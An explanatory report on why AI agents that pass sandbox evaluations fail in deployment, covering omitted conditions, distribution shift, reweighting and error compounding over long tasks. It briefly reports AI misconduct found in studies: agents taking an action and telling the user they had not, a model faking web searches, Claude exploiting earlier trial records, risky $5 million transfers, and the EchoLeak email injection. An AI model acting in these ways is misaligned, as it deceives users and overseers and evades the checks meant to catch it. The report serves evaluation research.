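# Failures of AI agents caused by real-world conditions missing from their tests

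## What an AI test environment contains and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions through tools. A tool is anything that lets a language model do more than produce text, such as a command line, a web browser, an email program or a connection to a bank. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and manage files. Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox before deploying it. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The test is called an evaluation, and deployment is the use of the agent on real tasks, with real data, accounts and people.

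Some agents pass their evaluations and then do harm in deployment, partly because the test environment leaves out much of what they will encounter there. A missing condition is a feature of deployment that is absent from the test and that changes how the agent behaves or how much harm it does.

### One repair in two places

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) illustrates the parts of an evaluation with an invented coding task. The agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. It can read files, edit them and run tests. A harness, which is ordinary software around the language model, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, so any evaluation of "an agent" measures the model and the harness together.

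When the agent stops, graders score the result. Two tests check that the system now rejects an empty password and a missing one. Automatic checkers look for flaws in the code, a language model judges its quality, and another check searches the security log for a record of the blocked login. One attempt at the task is called a trial. The transcript is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results during the trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the agent stops. The transcript and the outcome can differ. For example, an agent may report at the end of a transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

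Every trial starts from a clean copy because data left over from earlier trials can distort the score. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the recorded history of earlier trials. Sandboxes also differ in how strictly they isolate the agent. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a protocol that grades isolation separately for the tools an agent may use, the protection of the machine it runs on, and its access to networks, including the internet.

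Suppose the company now puts the same agent to work on the same fault in its live system. The repair still takes a few changed lines. The agent works with an engineer's credentials (passwords and access keys), which also open the customer database and the controls that release new code to the public. Other engineers change the files while it works. The tests take forty minutes and sometimes fail because another service is down. People outside the company have commented on the bug report, and a second agent reviews the change. If the agent decides to clear every login session to be safe, several thousand customers lose whatever they were doing. In the sandbox, the same command empties a table of ten invented users, which is refilled before the next trial.

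According to *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a test establishes that a system had some property in one sandbox, over the scenarios the testers ran. The result supports a conclusion about deployment only as far as certain assumptions hold, including that the sandbox resembles the real environment in the relevant respects, that the scenarios cover the events that will occur, and that the monitors record what goes wrong. Under the paper's weakest-link rule, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. A hundred passed trials of the login repair are good evidence that the agent can write the patch, but almost none that it will handle production credentials safely, since no trial contained any.

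### The missing conditions and why testers omit them

The conditions missing from tests fall into four groups: live credentials and irreversible actions; long runs, large data and faults; strangers and other agents; and uncertainty about whether the surroundings are real. All are cases of distribution shift, which means that the mix of situations in a test differs from the mix in use. Testers have decent reasons for leaving out each group.

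Tests leave out live credentials for safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that production databases, live websites and financial services cannot absorb the trial and error of an agent in training, so testers build substitutes. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that use add-on instructions and code from third parties, replaces every outside request, database operation and release command with a local stand-in. Many of these are stubs, small programs that return a fixed reply and record what the agent asked for. Testers can see whether the agent chooses a dangerous command, but not the consequences, such as a backup turning out not to exist or a customer paying twice. Singh and colleagues describe this as the recurring weakness of agent sandboxes, which leave out physical, legal, identity, privacy and security consequences.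 Restoring the environment to a clean start between trials also makes every action reversible.

Test environments leave out faults and large, messy surroundings to keep runs repeatable and costs down. *DynSTEER* (2026), a study of how to review an agent's run stage by stage, ran 509 tool-use scenarios on local software instead of live web services. Live services go down, change their data formats, respond slowly and limit the number of requests, and any of these would make two runs of the same scenario hard to compare. Outside calls can also leak data and run up bills. The study also sampled 100 programming tasks. When the packaged software for a task failed to load, it counted the run as an infrastructure failure and excluded it from the comparison, which left 39 tasks. This is sensible for a study of scoring methods, but a deployed agent has to do something when its surroundings break,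 and scores that exclude these failures don't show what it would do.

Long tasks take a lot of computing time to test. Model outputs vary, so testers want several trials of each task, and each trial of a two-day task takes two days.

Other people and agents make tests hard to repeat because testers don't control when they act. If a colleague edits a file at a different moment in each trial, a change in the agent's score may come from the timing of the edit. Testers therefore script the other people's actions or, as Anthropic recommends for customer-service agents, have a second language model play the user. They also do this for safety, since an evaluation is meant to avoid exposing the public to an untested agent.

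Test environments also leave out uncertainty about whether the surroundings are real, but unlike the other omissions, this one is rarely deliberate. A sandbox is always staged, so an agent that assumes everything around it is staged will be right in every trial, and the assumption can't lower its score on an ordinary sandbox test. In deployment the assumption is wrong, and the agent may treat a real company as part of a test. Agents can pick up clues about where they are. When AISI prompted one to explore a sandbox with almost no outside network access, it identified the institute by name and inferred the full name of the person running it.

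### What benchmark designers report about the gap

In 2026, several developers of these tests wrote about what their tests leave out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents know when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead with one task, but should refuse or ask in the other because a fact is missing, a record is contradictory or a tool is broken. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs.

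Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, within a run, their environment changes only through the agent's own tool calls. The designers planted every trap beforehand. Real deployments, they write, are shared with other users, scheduled jobs and outside services, so a decision that was correct at the start of a task can become incorrect before its end. In the login repair, for example, a colleague might release a new version of the code while the agent is still checking its patch against the old one. Each sandbox also offered only 3 to 29 tools, and a tool always gave the same answer to the same request in the same state. Production systems may connect an agent to dozens of independent services that fail partially and report errors in nonstandard ways. The benchmark does not cover delegation between agents, hidden hostile instructions, or long tasks in which risk builds up gradually.

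The method requires many of these omissions. The two tests in a pair differ in only one detail, so a systematic difference in behaviour must come from that detail. A colleague making random edits would invalidate that inference.

Some benchmarks do include faults and large data. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) altered the tools' replies in 182 of its 580 scenarios, adding error messages, gaps, ambiguous matches, hostile instructions, or up to 1,500 words of padding. It also came closer to deployment by running agents on three software frameworks that companies use. The paper criticizes most earlier safety benchmarks for relying on simulated or custom-built environments.

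The paper does not list its limitations, but its rules for building scenarios show what the test leaves out. All the tool replies are simulated. The rules exclude scenarios with several equally valid routes, because graders could not score them consistently, and scenarios without a dependable solution. One rejected request was for the refund status of all of a customer's returned orders. No available tool could list returned orders, so the language model that drafted the scenario had made up four order numbers that nothing in the run could have supplied. A deployed customer-service agent will get requests like this one, and a tester would want to know if it responds by inventing order numbers.

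The scenarios are also short, averaging about two dependent steps. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 82.3 on one-step scenarios to 51.2 on seven-step ones. An average over mostly short scenarios will therefore overstate how well an agent will do on longer tasks.

Differences between test and production can also bias results against the agent. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) ran coding agents inside Docker, a common system for isolating programs. The paper calls the sandbox necessary for security and reproducibility, but cautions that production differs in its tools, outside connections, permissions and system policies, which may affect how far the results transfer. For example, a stricter policy in production could block an action that succeeded in the test. Such caveats establish that real-world conditions are missing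 from the tests, but it takes incidents and experiments to determine whether their absence hides harmful behaviour.

### Which failures count

As a working criterion, a failure belongs to this subject if adding the missing condition to the test would have exposed it. For example, the mistake of the agent that clears every login session would show up if the sandbox had a realistic population of users in the middle of tasks and a grader that checked whether their work survived. The grader counts as part of the missing condition because without it the agent could do the same damage in the test and still pass.

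This report does not cover failures caused simply by an agent's lack of skill. If an agent's patch locks out people with valid passwords, one more ordinary test would catch the error, with no added realism. Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded are of this kind. In the scenarios where the warning sign appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had already received that sign in a tool's reply, so the sandbox had supplied the information it needed.

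This report also excludes deliberate misuse. If an employee tells the agent to leave a hidden way into the login system and it does, the result is deliberate, however realistic the sandbox was. The report does include cases where a stranger hides instructions in a comment on the bug report, because the agent's owner wants an honest repair and the attack arrives through a channel that the test left empty.

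Some failures happen because people ignored a problem that a test had shown. Three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated balance was too low. If a company gave one of those models a well-funded account and the money left, the test would already have revealed the problem.

The criterion is a counterfactual, and applying it to a real incident takes judgment. "Would have exposed" has to mean "would have exposed given enough trials", since a test of a hundred runs, however realistic, will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand. Incidents also have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the available tools and information, and cognitive errors such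 as overlooking or misreading an input. It applies this scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The email was a contextual factor. Copilot's surrounding software did not filter it out, and the model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's. Attributing EchoLeak to the absence of strangers from tests is compatible with these other causes, because it means only that a test inbox containing hostile mail would have exposed the weakness.

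### Incidents and experiments as evidence

Evidence about conditions missing from tests comes mostly from incident reports and experiments. Incident reports do not show how often a failure occurs. A report that an agent deleted a company's database proves that this can happen, but outsiders cannot tell how many agents had the same access that month and deleted nothing. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, and usually lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to test competing explanations. Developers have far better records of their own agents but little incentive to share some of what they find.

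Experiments count every run, so they can measure how often agents fail, but they lack realism. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, Liu and colleagues found that it took the critical action and then told the user it had not. No public incident database could provide such a rate. But the users in those runs were invented, and each model attempted each task only once. When the researchers repeated tasks with two of the models, some individual results flipped. Monitoring deployed agents provides a large amount of data on real behaviour, but Anthropic notes that there is no known right answer to grade against and that problems reach users before the developers hear of them.

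## How a change in the mix of situations misleads a test

A test score is an average over the situations the testers chose. If the same kinds of situation occur in different proportions in deployment, the average changes even when the agent does not. This problem predates AI agents and appeared in an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Census workers wrote the training samples, and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) recall in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that systems with error rates below 1% on samples like the training data did substantially worse on the students' writing.

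### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for a situation, meaning everything the agent has to go on when it acts: the request, the files, the tools, the credentials. Write y for the correct response. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the probability that a randomly drawn case consists of situation x with correct response y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Distribution shift means that p(x, y), the joint distribution of situations x and correct responses y, differs between test and deployment. This distribution can be written as p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each situation occurs and p(y | x) describes which response is right in that situation. It can also be written as p(y) p(x | y), where p(y) is how often each response is the right one and p(x | y) describes the situations that call for it.

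In covariate shift, the mix of situations, p(x), changes, but the right response to each situation, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, an agent asked to repair the practice copy of a website might hold a key that opens the live site instead. Such credential mismatches occur at different rates in the test and in deployment, but the right response in both is to stop and ask.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose an agent screens refund claims and refers 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones to a person. If half the test claims are fraudulent, 95% of its referrals in the test are correct. If one claim in a thousand is fraudulent in deployment, fewer than 2% of its referrals there are correct, even though fraudulent claims look the same. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) measured this kind of effect in language models that look for money laundering in transaction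 records. On a test set enriched with illicit transactions, the best model had an F1 score of 50.6%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of illicit transactions caught. When the results were reweighted to match the full data, where 0.12% of transactions are illicit, a different model came first, and its score was only 0.25%, barely more than flagging every transaction would get.

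Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same situation calls for a different response. Suppose a company lowers the largest refund an agent may pay without approval from $200 to $50. Last month the agent should have paid a $100 claim, but now it must send that claim to a manager. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example from language, in which a negative word becomes slang for something good.

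For agents, the line between covariate and concept shift depends on what the input x includes. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed a tool so that it multiplied a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and updated its description. If x is only the user's request, the same x now has a different correct answer, which is concept shift. If x also includes the tool descriptions, x has changed but the rule for answering it has not, which is covariate shift. A tester can therefore turn many concept shifts into covariate shifts by describing situations in more detail. But the more detailed the descriptions are, the fewer of the situations found in deployment the test will contain.

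### Correcting a score by reweighting

A tester who knows how often each situation occurs in both places can correct for covariate shift. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails in situation x. The failure rate in deployment is the sum

R = Σ p_deploy(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_test(x) gives

R = Σ p_test(x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_test(x)] × f(x)

To estimate the failure rate in deployment, the tester runs the test as usual, counts each failure in situation x as w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_test(x) failures, and divides the total by the number of runs. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

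*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) covers fitting a statistical model to a sample whose mix of situations differs from the population's. It weights each observation by how common its situation is in the population, divided by how common it is in the sample. With a large sample, these weights are best if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its settings matches the truth. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. Equal weights can still give the wrong failure rate for an agent, because the average depends on the mix whenever the agent fails more often in some situations than in others.

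Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of ordinary situations and in 20% of those with a credential mismatch. If mismatches make up 0.1% of the test, its failure rate there is

0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.12%

If they make up 10% of deployment, the rate becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

The same agent fails about 17 times as often in deployment as in the test, because mismatches make up 10% of situations in deployment but only 0.1% in the test. To correct for this, each test result can be weighted by its situation's share in deployment divided by its share in the test. The weights are 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 for a mismatch and 0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.9 for an ordinary situation, which give a weighted average failure rate of 2.1%.

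On average, that is. A test of 10,000 runs will contain about ten mismatches, and the agent will fail in about two of them. Each of those failures adds a full percentage point to the estimate, so the result depends heavily on luck:

| Failures among the mismatches | Chance of that number | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.1% |
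| 4 or more | 14% | 4.1% or more |

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points. Ten thousand runs with the deployment mix would reduce it to 0.14 percentage points, and the reweighted test would need nearly a million runs to reach the same precision.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem when it compared importance-weighted estimates of rare failures with direct counts. Where the samples covered the failures worst, the estimates were far below the count, or far above it when a rare failure appeared once and accounted for the whole estimate. The study could measure coverage only afterwards, using reference counts that an auditor would not have.

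One remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this when predicting four CodeLlama models' scores on coding benchmarks from reweighted results on other benchmarks. Its predictions of code correctness were off by 1.1% on average. Capping makes an estimate steadier but biases it, and the bias is worst for the rare, dangerous cases. In the credential example, a cap of 10 would make the estimate settle at about 0.3% instead of 2.1%.

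It is better to change the test. If testers put a mismatch into half of the 10,000 runs, the weights become 0.2 and 1.8, and the standard error falls to 0.07 points, half of what the deployment mix would give. A test with a very unrealistic mix can therefore still give a precise estimate if the tester knows the real mix and weights the results to match it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes publishing a score for each subject in general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large exam in many subjects, so that users can weight the subjects by their own usage. But the weights depend on how well the tester knows the deployment mix. If mismatches turn out to be 5% of deployment and not 10%, the true rate is 1.1%.

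### Situations the test never contained

If the test contains no credential mismatches, their weight is 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no runs to apply it to. The ordinary runs still contribute 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09%, but the estimate omits the rest of the deployment rate.

Two agents could both fail in 0.1% of ordinary situations, while one handles every mismatch correctly and the other fails in all of them. Both are equally likely to produce any given set of results on a test without mismatches, so no calculation from those results can tell them apart. But if mismatches make up 10% of situations in deployment, the agents' failure rates there are 0.09% and 10.09%. Running the same test a million more times would estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely but still would not distinguish the agents.

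Reweighting requires that every situation that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test. Shi and colleagues make this their first assumption, but it can be hard to check in practice. They estimate the weights from smooth probability models fitted to the prompts, and such models usually give every conceivable prompt some tiny probability. The assumption can then hold in the formula even if the benchmark lacks some kind of task that occurs in deployment.

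Most of the missing conditions described earlier are of this sort. If no trial contains production credentials, the test gives them zero probability, and a tester has to add them or assume how the agent would behave with them. Robotics researchers vary a robot's training surroundings widely so that it is less likely to meet conditions in deployment that it never met in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to tool-using agents with 22 kinds of disturbance, including misleading tool descriptions and unreliable tools.

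### A limit on how much worse things can get

Learning theory offers an upper limit on the error in a new setting, even without weights. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Call the original setting the source S and the new one the target T, and let H be the set of classifiers under consideration. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

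ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the error rate in the target, which the tester wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the source.

D measures how different the two settings are, as far as classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H may disagree more often in a sample from one setting than in a sample from the other. D is twice the largest such difference between the source and target samples, over all pairs in H. Calculating it requires examples of situations from both settings, but not the correct answers for them.

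The square-root term allows for chance error in estimating D from m examples of each setting. The v in this term is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible H is. It is the largest number of cases that the classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves over both settings. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both settings, and good results in the source don't indicate how well a classifier will do in the target.

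The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, h's error rate is at most that classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, it is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound, apart from the allowance for chance.

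In the credential example, the agent can be treated as a classifier that either proceeds or stops, and the test contains no mismatches. Two classifiers that differ only on mismatches never disagree in the test but disagree 10% of the time in deployment, so ½D is 10%. If some classifier is right everywhere, λ is zero, and with perfect knowledge of D the bound is 0.1% + 10% = 10.1%. This is almost exactly the failure rate of the agent that fails in every mismatch. The bound is correct, but it describes the worst case, and it is the same for the agent that handles every mismatch correctly.

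This limit is seldom useful for real agents. Even with a VC dimension of 10, ten thousand examples from each setting and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone adds 0.57, or 57 percentage points of error, to the limit. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, which push the limit past 100%. Computing D exactly is intractable for most useful sets of classifiers, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two settings apart. Calculating λ requires the correct responses in deployment, which testers mostly don't have before release.

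D also tends to be large, because tests are easy to tell apart from real use. In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own runs into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of the production conversations. If H contains that detector and a classifier that always answers "no", ½D is at least 0.93, so the bound permits a 93% failure rate in real use for an agent with a perfect test score.

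The theorem also assumes yes-or-no answers and independent cases, but an agent produces long sequences of actions. As Lv and colleagues point out, a disturbance at one step alters what the agent sees at every later step.

### Agents that tie on the test

A test that leaves out some situations also can't help developers choose between agents that differ only in those situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the standard procedure determines which one the developer gets.

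In one experiment from that study, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the highest ordinary test score would have helped little.

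A flaw that every copy of a model shares is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that fitted those data well would tend to use it. Underspecification arises where the data don't favour one solution over another, which D'Amour and colleagues link to a lack of support. For example, two versions of the login-repair agent might both fail in 0.1% of ordinary situations, while one fails in 2% of mismatches and the other in 20%. A test without mismatches leaves the choice between them to chance. If 10% of situations in deployment are mismatches, one version will fail about seven times as often as the other.

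The evidence on language models is more reassuring, within limits. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found them highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models with different seeds agree well on frequent words and less well on rare ones. This fits the theory, since the models agree where data are plentiful. Only the larger models came back into agreement later in training. But the largest model in *PolyPythias* had 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and predicting words is very different from deciding what to do with someone else's password.

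When a company compares models to choose an agent, a near tie on a test can be quite misleading. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with command-line tasks that an agent had solved. They identified an assumption behind each solution, such as a folder being writable, and changed the environment so that it no longer held. They kept the instructions and grading the same and checked that each task could still be solved. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 75.9% of the time and Kimi-2.6 73.8%. After the changes, their success rates fell to 46.6% and 61.4%. Across seven models, the average drop was between 16 and 31 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks.

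These losses don't estimate the losses in deployment, because the researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution. In the notation above, they measured f(x) for one kind of situation, and a company would still need to know how often its own systems change in such ways. The reversal in ranking is harder to dismiss, because anyone who chose between those two models on the original tasks would have picked the one that adapts worse.

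A model's motive can also be underspecified. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives two reasons why training for good behaviour may fail: the training situations cover too little, or more than one motive is compatible with the right behaviour in them. The study gave models that coordinate international trade either an egalitarian motive or a profit motive, then examined them in episodes where the two motives lead to different actions. A test limited to episodes where both motives lead to the same action would give the same score to models with either motive.

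Bad behavior learned in one situation also doesn't necessarily appear in another. Researchers have found that training a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect is weaker when a prompt's internal representation is farther from those of the harmful training examples. A test made up of distant prompts could therefore find few problems in a model that misbehaves on closer ones.

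### How much real use shifts

Some drift is unavoidable because the world changes after the test. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. The models did worse the further apart the training and test years were, and they did worse on later text than on earlier text. They also ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks. Scores from older evaluation data were worse predictors of performance in the following year. Predicting from the latest year's score alone reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years, which is closer to what benchmarks normally do. Drift can also raise accuracy. Over the years covered, two GPT-5.6 models became less accurate at predicting scientific citations but more accurate at answering questions about the news.

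A change in who uses a model may affect its performance more than a change in when it is used. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024 by date, type of user and location. They trained small models on one group's prompts, then tested each on a second group's prompts against a model trained on that second group. When the groups differed only in date, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When they differed in type of user or location, it lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%. The study's design may explain part of this contrast, since the models in the date comparison drew on overlapping months. Still, a small measured shift can have a large effect. By the study's main measure of similarity, the prompts of different user types were closer to each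 other than prompts from different dates, yet the mismatch between user types did far more damage.

In the OpenAI study of ordinary chat, by contrast, changes in what people asked over a few months misled the forecast less than differences between the test environment and the live product. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they could separate errors due to outdated conversations from errors due to the replay environment. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Predictions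 from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were less accurate than those from recent conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 against 1.75.

They caution that these results don't extend to sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, if a company starts letting its assistant make payments, replaying last month's conversations won't test that ability, because the assistant made no payments in them.

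## How errors grow when an agent acts over many steps

An agent's actions affect what it faces next, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one email has no effect on which email arrives next. If the login-repair agent runs the tests, it gets a report to read, but if it clears every login session, it has to deal with the customers it logged out. Testers can give every spam filter the same thousand emails, but two agents that start the same task may be in quite different situations by the tenth step. An agent that makes a mistake early has to do the rest of the task in the situation it created.

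Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards for their actions, describes such tasks as Markov decision processes. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) defines a Markov decision process by its states, actions, transition probabilities and payoffs. A state s describes the surroundings at one moment. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The payoff, or reward, is a number that measures how well things are going. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, so an agent that has stopped learning is a policy. Kearns and Singh assume that the agent can observe the state, but concede that this may be impractical. A deployed agent can't see, for example, that last night's backup failed.

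Environment shift is a change in the transition probabilities or the rewards between test and deployment. In a sandbox, the command that releases new code may call a stub that returns "success" and changes nothing. In production, the same command replaces the public website, so the transitions differ. The rewards differ if the test gives full marks for a login page that rejects empty passwords, but the company also cares whether its customers kept their work. Environment shift usually causes covariate shift too, because different transitions lead the same agent to different states.

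### A small error at every step

Kearns and Singh wanted to know how accurate a program's model of its environment must be before the program can rely on plans made with it. Their answer, the simulation lemma, also applies to a sandbox, which is a model of deployment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out a version for runs of H steps. It compares the same policy in two environments with the same states and actions, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In every state, the expected rewards may differ by at most ε_R. The probabilities of the next state may differ by at most ε_T, summed over all possible next states. If V is the expected total reward over the run, then

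|V_deploy − V_test| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1) / 4

The ε_R term grows in proportion to the run's length, since each of the H rewards can differ from its value in the test by up to ε_R. The ε_T term grows with the square of the run's length. At each step, the agent has a probability of at most ε_T / 2 of reaching a different next state than in the test. The bound is half of ε_T because ε_T counts this probability twice, once for the states that lose it and once for the states that gain it. From the wrong state, the agent may lose all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run. This can happen at any of the H steps, with (H − 1) / 2 steps left on average, so a run ten times as long has about a hundred times the possible loss from this term.

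Suppose a live service has a 0.1% chance of revoking the agent's access at each step, and the sandbox never revokes it. The chance of at least one revocation over n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose also that each step with access earns a reward of 1 and that an agent without access earns nothing for the rest of the run. The two environments differ by ε_T = 0.002.

| Steps in the run | Chance of a revocation | Expected reward lost | Limit from the lemma |
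|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 39% | 106 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 4,007 | 12,498 |

Even a short pilot in the live service could miss the problem, since there is a 37% chance that no revocation occurs in twenty runs of 50 steps each.

For 5,000 steps, the lemma's limit is more than twice the total reward available, so it rules out no possible loss. Lobel and Parr trace this to the standard proof, which adds the same amount to the difference between the two environments at every step, so the total eventually exceeds the largest difference possible. They instead track how much probability the environments still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T / 2)ᵗ, or 0.999ᵗ in the example. The limit they derive from this equals the losses in the table. They also prove that no smaller limit holds in general, using a pair of environments much like these, one of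 which has a state with no reward and no exit.

The losses are this large because the agent never recovers. If it instead asked for new access and lost ten steps each time, a 5,000-step run would lose about 50 steps, or 1%, even though at least one revocation is almost certain. A tester therefore needs to know both how often revocations occur and what the agent does afterwards, and can't learn either from a sandbox without revocations.

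The lemma helps little when a condition is missing altogether. If the release command never leads to the same state in the sandbox as in production, ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and even the improved limit does not rule out losing every reward after the first step. Choosing an agent by its test results can also double the error. Lobel and Parr show that these results may be too high for the agent the developers pick and too low for the one that would have done best.

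### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Programs that learn by copying an expert have a similar problem. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play a kart-racing game and Mario Bros. using images from the games and an expert's actions. A good driver rarely leaves the road, so a program that copies one sees hardly any examples of a kart on the grass, and its training is little help if it ends up there.

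Let ε be the probability that the learner makes a mistake in the situations the expert gets into. If each step costs at most 1, the learner's expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which costs really do grow this way for small ε. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction, so an error can carry forward. The expected number of mistakes is

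T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent whose mistakes did not carry forward would average 0.05 mistakes in 50 steps and 5 in 5,000. If mistakes do carry forward, the formula gives an average of 1.2 in 50 steps and about 2,250 in 5,000.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner attempts the task, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and those answers are added to the training data for the next round. The extra cost from the learner's mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T², provided that mistakes are recoverable. This extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself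 reaches. u stays small if the expert could recover within a few steps, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u is about as large as T and the bound grows with T² again.

Scoring an agent's next action against a recording of an expert's work can badly overstate how well the agent will do alone, because the agent doesn't face the consequences of its own mistakes in such a test. A full sandbox run does expose the agent to those consequences, but only as far as the sandbox reproduces them.

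### Evidence from language-model agents

The revocation example assumes the same risk at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly suggested that an AI agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute that a task would take a person. If so, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks of about 20 minutes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned this hypothesis and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

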